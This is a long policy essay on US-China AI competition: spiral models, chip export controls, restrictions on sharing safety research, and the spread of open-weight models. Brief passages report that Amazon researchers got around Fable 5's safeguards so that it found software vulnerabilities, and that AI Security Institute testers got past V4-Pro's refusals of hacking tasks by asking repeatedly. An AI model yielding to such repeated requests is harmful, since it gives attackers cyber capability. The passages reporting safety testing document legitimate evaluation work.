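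The history of the talks only partly supports Bessent's remark. The American lead may have made China more eager to talk, especially after Mythos. But the United States was also ahead in 2024, when the talks failed, and American interest in talks seems to have grown as the lead shrank. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers suspect that Washington seeks guardrails when its technological advantage is small and prefers pressure when it is overwhelming. If they are right, a larger lead would make the United States less likely to offer an agreement, even if it improved the terms.

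Whether to build strength first also depends on the rival. If the rival would refuse every limit, there is no agreement to lose, and pressure may be the only way to change its mind. A willing rival would already sign something, so racing can gain only an improvement on those terms. In the example of an agreement worth ten points over ten years, a two-year wait leaves eight years of protection, so the later terms would have to be 25% better to make up for the delay. With a 40% chance that the opportunity never returned, they would have to be more than twice as good.

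## How racing makes a willing rival hostile

Racing can also end a rival's willingness to accept restraint. The rival infers the racing state's aims from its actions and may decide that it can no longer safely hold back.

### Spirals and deterrence

Robert Jervis described how this happens in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, a book of 1976. His spiral model has four steps:

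1. A state arms because it is afraid.
2. It knows that its own motives are defensive, and assumes that the rival knows this too.
3. The rival can see the arms but not the motives, so it arms as well.
4. The first state thinks the rival had nothing to fear, so it takes the reply as a sign of aggression and arms further.

A security dilemma can arise between governments that understand each other perfectly. In a spiral, the governments also misread each other, which makes each side more hostile as well as better armed. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* uses "spiral" more broadly to mean any self-reinforcing conflict, and counts the security dilemma as one of several causes.

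*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives an example from before the First World War, when Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British often forgot that their own navy could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

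Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum covered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It left out the possibility that neither would build. An official who assumes that China won't pause likewise leaves out the possibility that both sides would hold back.

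In the deterrence model, by contrast, the danger is an ambitious rival that thinks its opponent is weak, so holding back invites aggression. The usual example is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. He occupied Prague six months later. According to course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, a state in both models wrongly expects its policy to make the rival comply, whether it is threatening a frightened rival or appeasing a greedy one.

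| What the state does | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| Arms or adds pressure | The rival arms more | The rival backs down |
| Eases off | The rival eases off too | The rival demands more |

The bottom row, where the state eases off, is the better test. A rival that arms after the state does may have planned to arm anyway, but its response to the state easing off is harder to attribute to existing plans. A government that always races never sees that response.

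Jervis argues that a state can wait and see what its rival does if it could survive being cheated. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States was safe enough to wait, while supporters thought catastrophe would be almost certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. A lead in AI could also make the United States safe enough to wait. But Jervis points out that a state that is safe because it is stronger than all others also frightens them.

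### What a rival learns from a race

Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, refined the spiral model by treating the rival as learning from the other side's behaviour. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he argues that trustworthy states can reassure each other with costly signals, provided they are willing to risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy states are. He applies this to Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million troops without asking for anything in return. A leader planning an attack would have been reluctant to do that.

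Racing can signal that a state seeks dominance. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose China thinks the United States is equally likely to be seeking dominance or merely afraid. A state seeking dominance would race 90% of the time, and a fearful one 50% of the time. If China sees the United States race, its estimate that the United States seeks dominance should rise from 50% to 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 64%.

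Suppose China had first made a credible offer of restraint. A fearful state would then have much less reason to race, and might do so only 10% of the time. If the United States raced anyway, China's estimate should rise to 90% (0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1)). Racing after a credible offer therefore does more damage than racing when no offer was made.

This can be enough to make a willing rival unwilling. If the same percentages apply to the next decision, China's estimate of the chance that the United States would hold back in response to its offer falls from 50% to 18% after the refusal. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state very afraid of catastrophe would pause even if it were only 5% confident in the other side, so it would stay willing. A state that needed 30% confidence would no longer be willing.

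The 90% figure assumes that China knows its offer was believable. If China thinks there was only an even chance that Washington believed it, a fearful America would have raced 30% of the time, and the estimate rises only to 75%. But China knows whether it was sincere, and may forget that Washington doesn't. If China assumes the Americans believed the offer when they didn't, it will conclude that they want dominance when they may only have been sceptical.

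The existing Chinese proposals contain no cap or freeze and leave a lot of room for honest doubt. The United States has not clearly refused an offer of the kind that would justify the jump to 90%, though Beijing may think it has.

### The chip controls

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing to include trying to slow competitors. The clearest American example is the export controls on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

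The official reason for the controls is national security, in particular keeping American chips out of Chinese weapons programmes. But in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. It had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to researchers who wanted to govern AI by governing its hardware. These researchers first worried about misuse by anyone, but in 2021 and 2022 the focus narrowed to China.

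| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New performance thresholds that cover more chips | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment; 140 companies added to a blacklist | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter, but the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce it |
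| April 2025 | Ban on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to satisfy the earlier rules | Tighter, until the administration reversed it that summer |
| January 2026 | Conditions for selling the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for remote access and for shipments to five more countries | Tighter |

The rule of 19 November closes a gap that let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not import. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold equals roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, and the rule applies worldwide. Most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand also need a licence, unless the customer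 is a qualifying American company.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent runs the Treasury and leads the AI talks, so Beijing could hardly blame the rule on officials who knew nothing about the talks.

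### How China reads the controls

Chinese officials do not accept that the controls are defensive. In June, during the thaw between the two presidents' first summits, the commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls in the name of security, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). The foreign ministry responded to the November rule by accusing Washington of unjustifiably suppressing China's technology industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry complained that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports.

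Governments say such things whether or not they believe them, so the views of Chinese experts are more useful. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes a "binary logic" in Washington of staying dominant and preventing China from catching up. The Fudan analysts remained critical even when Washington loosened its chip controls. In May the United States reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, but the American government would take a share of the revenue. The chips would also pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering and back doors. The analysts thought accepting these terms would mean recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain.

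So a concession that looked generous in Washington came across in Shanghai as another form of control. This makes it harder to reverse a spiral with a single friendly gesture. By Kydd's reasoning, a signal reassures only if a state seeking dominance would be unlikely to send it, but such a state might willingly sell its second-best chips for a share of the revenue.

### What China did in response

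China's reaction to the controls was fairly restrained at first. In 2023 and 2024 it restricted exports of gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony, mainly in response to American technology controls, according to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *China's mineral export restrictions* (2025). Until late 2024 these restrictions applied to all countries.

On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington announced its new controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. This was China's first mineral restriction aimed specifically at America, according to CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet*. Trivium China's *China showcases its export control regime with new critical minerals curbs* calls this a marked change in how China retaliates. A Chinese industry body also told companies to reconsider using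 American chips, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China bans key chip component exports to US*.

In October 2025 China went further by announcing licensing rules for products containing its rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* notes that the rules singled out advanced logic and memory chips at almost the same technical thresholds as the American controls. China was copying the policy it had condemned, although the Swedish institute attributes most of China's 2025 restrictions to the tariff war. Beijing suspended the October rules in November under a trade truce.

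China also turned away from American chips, ordering new state-funded data centres to use domestic ones shortly after the United States had eased its sales restrictions, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*. On the simplest version of the spiral model, China should have responded to the American easing with its own. Beijing may instead have learned from three years of changing rules that Washington could cut off supplies again, which it partly did in November 2026. But China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, which sped up an existing policy. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that from 2014 to 2025 Chinese capacity for older types of chip grew four times as fast as world demand.

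China retaliated over trade and supply, but none of these measures was a refusal to limit AI, and China still agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel. There is good evidence that the controls made China less willing to depend on the United States, but much less evidence that they made it unwilling to accept a mutual limit.

### The missile gap

During the Cold War, the United States armed itself because of a false belief, and the Soviet Union followed. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that he could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign.

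Satellite photographs disproved the supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 the American estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and historians now think about four were operational. The United States expanded its forces anyway, and by 1967 it had more than 1,000 land-based intercontinental missiles and 656 submarine-launched missiles.

The Americans were wrong about what weapons Moscow had, but that doesn't show they were wrong about what it would agree to. Some evidence suggests Khrushchev wanted to spend less on the military. In January 1960 he announced a cut of 1.2 million troops, about a third of the Soviet armed forces. In July 1961 he suspended the cut and raised military spending, citing Kennedy's own increases. This looks like a spiral, though Khrushchev had also revived the Berlin crisis with an ultimatum the month before, and his boasts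 had helped create the American fear.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later accepted part of the blame. In a 1967 speech he said that with better information the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. He thought the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one, because Soviet planners must have feared that the United States wanted to be able to destroy their forces in a first strike. He added that the United States had not intended this.

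The strategist Albert Wohlstetter disagreed in the 1970s. He showed that American forecasts from the mid-1960s had usually underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy, and that American spending on strategic weapons had fallen during the Soviet build-up. Harold Brown, then defence secretary, summed up the objection in 1979: "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

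The timing supports each side for part of the period. The American lead, together with the Soviet retreat over Cuba in 1962, explains well why Moscow wanted to catch up. The lead explains less well why the Soviet Union kept building after it drew level in land-based missiles around 1969, since the United States had stopped adding to its own two years earlier. The Americans had not really stopped racing, however, because they were about to put several warheads on each missile. Rivalry between Soviet missile designers also drove the build-up, and would have done so whatever Washington believed.

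### Whether the race caused the hostility

Defenders of racing can reply that China and the United States were hostile before they raced for AI. The trade war began in 2018, Washington put the telecommunications company Huawei on its export blacklist in 2019, and the dispute over Taiwan is decades older. On this view, bad relations led to the chip controls, and abandoning the controls would not have made China friendly.

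They can also argue that racing doesn't inevitably produce a spiral, because relations improved in 2026 while both countries kept competing. Trump's visit to Beijing in May was the first by an American president in nine years, and Xi's state visit followed in September. The United States allowed some chip sales. The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026) reports that the two sides extended their trade truce by two months, and CBS News adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

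The thaw refutes that strong claim. It is weaker evidence that racing does no damage, because the United States loosened its chip controls and tariffs at the same time, and the spiral model predicts that relations improve when pressure falls.

Supporters of deterrence interpret the year differently. Several analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) think that Xi took what Trump offered and gave little back. China bought the soybeans it had promised but only a fraction of the other farm goods, and its rare-earth shipments stayed far below their earlier level. The truce came a few weeks after China's rare-earth rules of October 2025, which suggests that Chinese pressure on Washington worked.

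China's calm in November also has more than one possible explanation. The new chip rule took effect on the day the presidents met, and Xi still greeted Trump at the airport. In the Reuters report that AsiaOne republished, Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, says that the Chinese see such moves as "a natural part of the relationship". That could mean that the rule did little harm, or that China already expected the worst. In the earlier example, a China that was 90% sure that America sought dominance would become only about 94% sure after seeing it race again. Shen added that the Chinese had learned to carry out their promises step by step instead of all at once. An AI agreement carried out that way would take longer to provide any protection.

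Even where the controls did make China more hostile, only part of that hostility comes from America misjudging China's willingness to accept restraint. The United States would probably keep some chips from the Chinese military even if it were sure that Beijing would accept a limit on AI, and Amodei favours both caution and stricter controls. The misjudgment accounts only for the controls that Washington would otherwise have relaxed as part of an agreement. Fudan's analysts call chips the most readily verifiable test of each side's sincerity in the AI talks. Beijing would learn more about American motives from an American offer to relax specific controls in return for specific limits than from chip sales that give Washington a share of the revenue.

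## Treating AI as a security matter and the loss of shared safety research

Besides withholding chips, a racing state may close its models, laboratories and conferences to foreigners. It would then lose contact with the rival's safety researchers, who are working on problems that both countries need to solve.

### Two framings of the danger

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe a process they call securitization. A speaker, usually someone in authority, claims that a threat endangers the survival of the state or of something else people value. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim. The speaker can then take exceptional measures that the audience would not normally tolerate, such as secrecy or the suspension of ordinary rules.

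Ordinary security policy does not require anyone to claim that the nation's survival is at stake. For example, a legislature can pass a law against stealing AI models, and courts can apply it, without that claim. The term "securitization" describes how people treat a danger, and the danger may be real.

Macrosecuritization is the same process on a scale larger than a single state. In its widest form, the threat is to all of humanity.

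The national and the human framing of AI lead to opposite conclusions about safety research. If the danger is that China will build better AI, a technique for controlling powerful models is an asset to keep from China, since an army gets more use from a system that obeys. If the danger is that AI will escape everyone's control, the United States should want Chinese laboratories to have the technique too, because an accident in Shanghai could harm Americans as much as one in San Francisco. (Rendall's account of how the bomb became locked in begins with a similar disagreement.)

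An organisation can use both framings at once. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) notes reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. On 4 June the company published a warning about self-improving AI, and wrote that a meaningful pause would require laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions.

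### Limits on access by nationality

Eight days after that warning, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied to the company's own foreign employees, and the company had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of complying. The order's wording also covered foreign safety testers, such as those at the British government's AI institute, who had helped probe Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

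The government was worried about hacking. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find, and potentially exploit, software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same minor flaws. The government lifted the order after less than three weeks, but let Mythos 5 return only to approved US-based organisations.

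This comes close to securitization. Officials invoked national security without giving details in their letter, and took an exceptional step against a product with hundreds of millions of users. However, Anthropic publicly disputed the threat while obeying the order, and the full ban did not last. The order applied to Canadians as much as to Chinese nationals, so it is poor evidence of the harm done by misjudging China. It does show that safety researchers can lose access to a model overnight because of their nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that developers now have to consider whether they need to check their users' nationalities.

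Four days after the order, G7 leaders meeting in France discussed an exemption for a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* explains that supporters argued American models would help allies build better defences against rivals, especially China. China was not at the summit. Quartz reported that the next day its foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited every country to join the AI cooperation organisation that Beijing had proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries founded it in July, none of them a major Western democracy.

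By September the White House had its own "trusted partner" programme, which gives selected companies early access to the most advanced models. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that outsiders understood little about its rules.

### Visas, secrecy and caution

Other barriers affect researchers directly. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) lists visa restrictions, American limits on joint research with Chinese entities, and the legacy of the China Initiative. That programme began in 2018 to counter economic espionage and ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. A professor at a leading American public university told the publication that applicants from China's two best-known universities had become very hard to find. Ren Mengye of New York University said people worry about whether they should even give a talk in China.

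Classification hides research entirely, and it can alarm the rival it is meant to keep uninformed. American physicists stopped publishing work on nuclear fission in 1940. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped appearing, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb.

Self-censorship is harder to detect. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, compared the titles and abstracts of computer science papers from 2014–2017 with those from 2019–2023. "Surveillance" became 45% less frequent in papers with a Chinese affiliation but 17% more frequent worldwide. "Cryptography" fell by 63% in the Chinese-affiliated papers and by 6% worldwide. Words for civilian uses, such as agriculture and education, rose much faster in the Chinese-affiliated papers. Wagner suggests that researchers kept working together but described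 their work in safer terms. This is possible, but "drone" became about seven times as frequent in the Chinese-affiliated papers, and an author hiding military uses would be unlikely to choose that word. The samples were also small, and research topics may simply have changed.

Institutions can exclude people by accident. On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference run from San Diego, published a handbook that appeared to ban every institution on a broad database of American sanctions, including dozens of Chinese ones. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* explains that US law forbids it to review or publish work from people and institutions on one list, but the handbook had pointed to far more lists. The organisers apologised and corrected the rule after four days.

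By then the China Association for Science and Technology had accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. The association withdrew travel funding and said it would no longer count papers at the 2026 conference as achievements in assessing scientists. It kept to this after the apology, The Wire China reported, and some Chinese researchers decided not to submit papers for fear of harming their careers. The association's decision made the damage last the year, although the American error behind it was corrected after four days. The dispute also reached people from neither country, including a computer scientist in Singapore who, according to The Transmitter, refused to referee papers and still objected after the correction to American control over academic publishing.

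### The safety institutes

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in 2023. Britain renamed its own the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and put more emphasis on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. That June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its work now includes looking for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. The British institute still supported safety research after the change, starting a fund for work on controlling AI a few months after its renaming. But the American centre is now expected to inspect Chinese models for threats, which makes it more awkward to form a partnership with the people who test those models in China.

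In November 2024, a meeting in San Francisco launched an international network of AI safety institutes from nine countries and the European Union. China was left out, partly because of rivalry and partly because it had no single institute to invite at the time. The following February, it presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as its institute, though the association is itself a network of organisations.

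Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, and describe what that network had become by then in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs a large system for testing models, while groups in Beijing work on defining the risks and on international standards. Triolo thinks these bodies could now be serious partners. But the Shanghai laboratory also develops advanced models itself, as he points out, so an American official who shared a test with it would be sharing it with a competitor. He adds that there is little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to other companies' models before release.

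### What the publication figures show

Ren, who helped to organise the 2025 NeurIPS conference, said he sees "very few, if any" collaborations between America and China. But Knight, in *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, counted 141 papers at the conference with authors from both American and Chinese laboratories, compared with 134 of 4,497 the year before. Joint papers increased by 5% while the total grew by 18%, so their share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%.

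Longer series show a similar slowdown. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites Stanford University figures in which US-China AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in 2021. A study cited by The Wire China found that the partnership peaked in 2019. The Emerging Technology Observatory, however, found that joint AI papers were still increasing, by 3%, and that each country was by far the other's main partner. The sources cover different journals and years, and some count papers while others measure shares.

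Wagner's totals imply that China's internationally co-authored papers in all fields rose from about 140,000 in 2018 to 230,000 in 2025. Their share of China's output fell because purely domestic output rose faster. The share fell least in fields with military uses, such as computer science and engineering, where it dropped by 3 to 6 percentage points. It dropped by 8 to 24 points in subjects such as psychology and nursing. If security rules had caused most of the decline, the share should have fallen most in the fields with military uses. Wagner stresses that these data cannot establish what any policy caused, and that they do not include partnerships that never formed.

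*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the country whose researchers most often co-wrote AI safety papers with Americans. It was still first in 2022, the last year with complete data. But Americans wrote most of their safety papers without foreign co-authors, so even a complete break with China would have removed only a small part of the published work.

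Joint papers may still be better than average. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* bases the conclusion in its title on a dataset of five million AI papers. But strong researchers are more likely to find partners abroad, so they would probably have had some of that impact without collaborating.

### What rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of joint safety research. It can advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to commit sabotage. They assess four areas of work against these risks.

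| Area | Example | What could go wrong | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about the hardware, or a rival hides a back door in the tool | Less difficult |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | One side bends the standard to its own advantage | Less difficult |
| Infrastructure | Testing software, or a shared computing cluster | The rival uses it to build stronger models | More difficult |
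| Evaluations | Tests of a model's skill at hacking | The test reveals secrets, or ways to get more out of a model | More difficult |

These are expert judgements rather than measurements. Two of the co-authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues with Chinese scientists, so they have some interest in finding that cooperation is possible. But the reasoning is easy to check. Verification mostly confirms what a developer has already claimed, so it need not teach anyone how to build a better model. A rival that suspects a back door can insist on publishing the tool's code and paying people to find faults in it.

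Incident reporting looks like the simplest gain. Common standards would make the new incident channel between the American and Chinese governments more useful. In Shanghai, Graylin heard a proposal for a common list of incident types, a standard report form and agreed thresholds for raising the alarm. The proposal was modeled on the 1972 agreement by which the American and Soviet navies reduced dangerous encounters at sea while remaining enemies.

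Sharing evaluation methods requires more care because testers try to get the best possible performance from a model, and some of their methods improve its performance for all users. For example, telling models to think step by step raised their scores on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some products. Sharing tests for false or biased answers is much less risky. Rivals could also share ways to check whether a test is reliable, and Chinese specialists could help find failures that appear only in Chinese.

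Some safety techniques also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made chatbots better behaved and much more useful. A government would reasonably hesitate to share the next such technique with a rival.

### Dialogues outside government

Western and Chinese scientists have continued to discuss AI safety even where their officials have not. Since October 2023, senior researchers from both sides have met in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and issued joint statements on the risks. In Venice in 2024, they proposed research on verification, one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues later favoured.

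Such talks have influenced governments before. American and Soviet scientists debated missile defences at the Pugwash conferences during the 1960s, and in 1972 their governments agreed to limit those defences. Nobody can say how much the scientists contributed. Scientists can make an idea familiar to both sides, but they cannot open a company's laboratory to inspection or guarantee that a government will keep its word.

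American visitors to the 2026 meetings in Shanghai came away with different impressions. Triolo believed Chinese thinking about loss of control had advanced a great deal in a year. Graylin found that regulators still understood safety mainly as control of information, and that companies treated it as rules to comply with. Graylin expects proposals about criminals misusing AI to do better than those about AI escaping control. If Graylin is right, closer contact would have produced less research on loss of control than its American advocates hope.

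### Open papers and leaked capabilities

Safety researchers publish most of their work, so Chinese and American laboratories can largely learn about each other's finished results by reading papers, without meeting. For example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory built tests resembling Anthropic's without any formal partnership.

The argument is less convincing about what researchers leave out of their papers, such as failed experiments, details of accidents and anything that needs access to an unreleased model. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after reading examples that the public report omitted. Publication can also come too late. Goldstein puts the average interval between new models at four months, so a laboratory that waits six months to publish a warning gives its rival time to release at least one more model with the same flaw. An American inspector might also trust a measuring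 tool that the two countries built together more than a Chinese tool described in a paper.

Exchange can leak capabilities, as some fear. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing invented deep residual networks, which made much larger AI models practical to train, and researchers everywhere used the idea. But China can learn from American AI in many other ways, including reading published papers and copying models through their outputs, and a ban on joint work about incident reports would block none of them.

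Governments could share safety research more selectively, as the United States did during the Cold War. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, it gave the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States benefited from safer Soviet bombs, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Bucknall and colleagues suggest similarly sharing methods that stop an AI system from copying or improving itself without permission, if those methods reveal nothing sensitive.

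### How much restraint would have saved

Many of the barriers have causes that an agreement on AI would not have removed. Fears of espionage led to the China Initiative, and Washington would want to keep hacking tools away from criminals even if it fully trusted Beijing. China also has its own reasons for raising barriers. Graylin and colleagues cite reports from July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its most capable models.

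Restraint would have made the largest difference to safety research between governments. Governments that meant to jointly limit AI would have needed a common way to measure it, which would have given their testers a reason to work together. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. The experiment helped settle a dispute over monitoring that had held up a treaty limiting underground tests since 1974, and the treaty came into force in 1990. A state that avoids such work because it thinks its rival will never accept limits also fails to develop the tools that might make limits acceptable.

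But the superpowers did much of this while they were still building weapons against each other. A government can share safety research while it races, without any agreement to slow down. Washington could have invited China to observe when the institutes met in 2024, whatever it thought of Beijing's willingness to hold back, so only part of this loss comes from misjudging that willingness.

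## The spread of dangerous capabilities to third parties

A race can limit the exchange of safety research while speeding up the spread of the dangers that research addresses. The spread of dangerous AI capabilities to other states, groups or individuals is called proliferation. Two powers competing for customers and allies have reasons to supply them with models, chips and training. The recipients of most concern are those that neither government controls, such as a ransomware gang, a terrorist group or a state with a hostile neighbour.

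### Having, running and building a model

A group has a model when it holds a copy of the weights, the numbers that training produces. At four bits per weight, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 500 gigabytes and fits on a cheap portable drive.

Running the model takes chips with enough memory to hold all its weights. A server with eight Nvidia H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, and companies rent out such servers by the hour. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, a long attack on a simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that got equally far, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

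Building the next model is much harder, because it takes thousands of chips, a great deal of data and experienced staff. Even Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, relies on computing power abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses that access entirely.

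A gang that downloads a model can retrain it for a particular job at a small fraction of the cost of training the original, but it can't keep up with the most advanced models. A state that buys chips and hires researchers gains little at first but may eventually build its own models.

### Publishing weights to win users

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese open language models by March 2026, against 723 million for American ones. China had taken the lead only the previous July. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly while a company may download a model once and serve thousands of people. But other measures also put Chinese models ahead. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese families made up 60.5% of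 open-weight use in research papers that relied on a single family of models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese models processed 111 of the 210 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) in one week of November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on China, explains what a country gains by giving models away. Users adapt the models and find improvements, which attracts more users, and eventually the country with the most users can set technical standards. Luong leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or adopted it because it was short of chips.

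Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July because it did not have enough computing power to serve everyone. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines. To the extent that American chip controls caused this shortage, they gave Moonshot a reason to publish the weights.

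The United States competes in the same way, though less successfully. FedScoop (2025) reported that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. Microsoft (2026) posted an open letter in August arguing that American leadership depends more on a strong open ecosystem than on any one frontier model. The government's enthusiasm may have cooled since the plan. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* notes that a new national security strategy names 15 critical technology areas without mentioning open weights.

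If both governments agreed to limits, they could test models for skills such as hacking and forbid their companies to publish the weights of any that scored too high. A country that did this alone would lose users to its rival. A joint rule would remove that concern, but China would still give up more, since most leading American companies already keep their weights private.

### How far behind the open models are

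The time between the release of a closed model and an open one of equal ability gives defenders a chance to prepare. A bank or power company can use the closed model to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems before everyone has the same tool without safeguards. V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, but AISI's testers got around the refusals by asking a few more times.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) made another estimate, using an index of general ability to measure how long ago a public closed model first matched the best open model's score.

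| Estimate by | Ability | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The last figure is for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so third parties would have waited about three months longer for the same general ability if only American companies had published open models.

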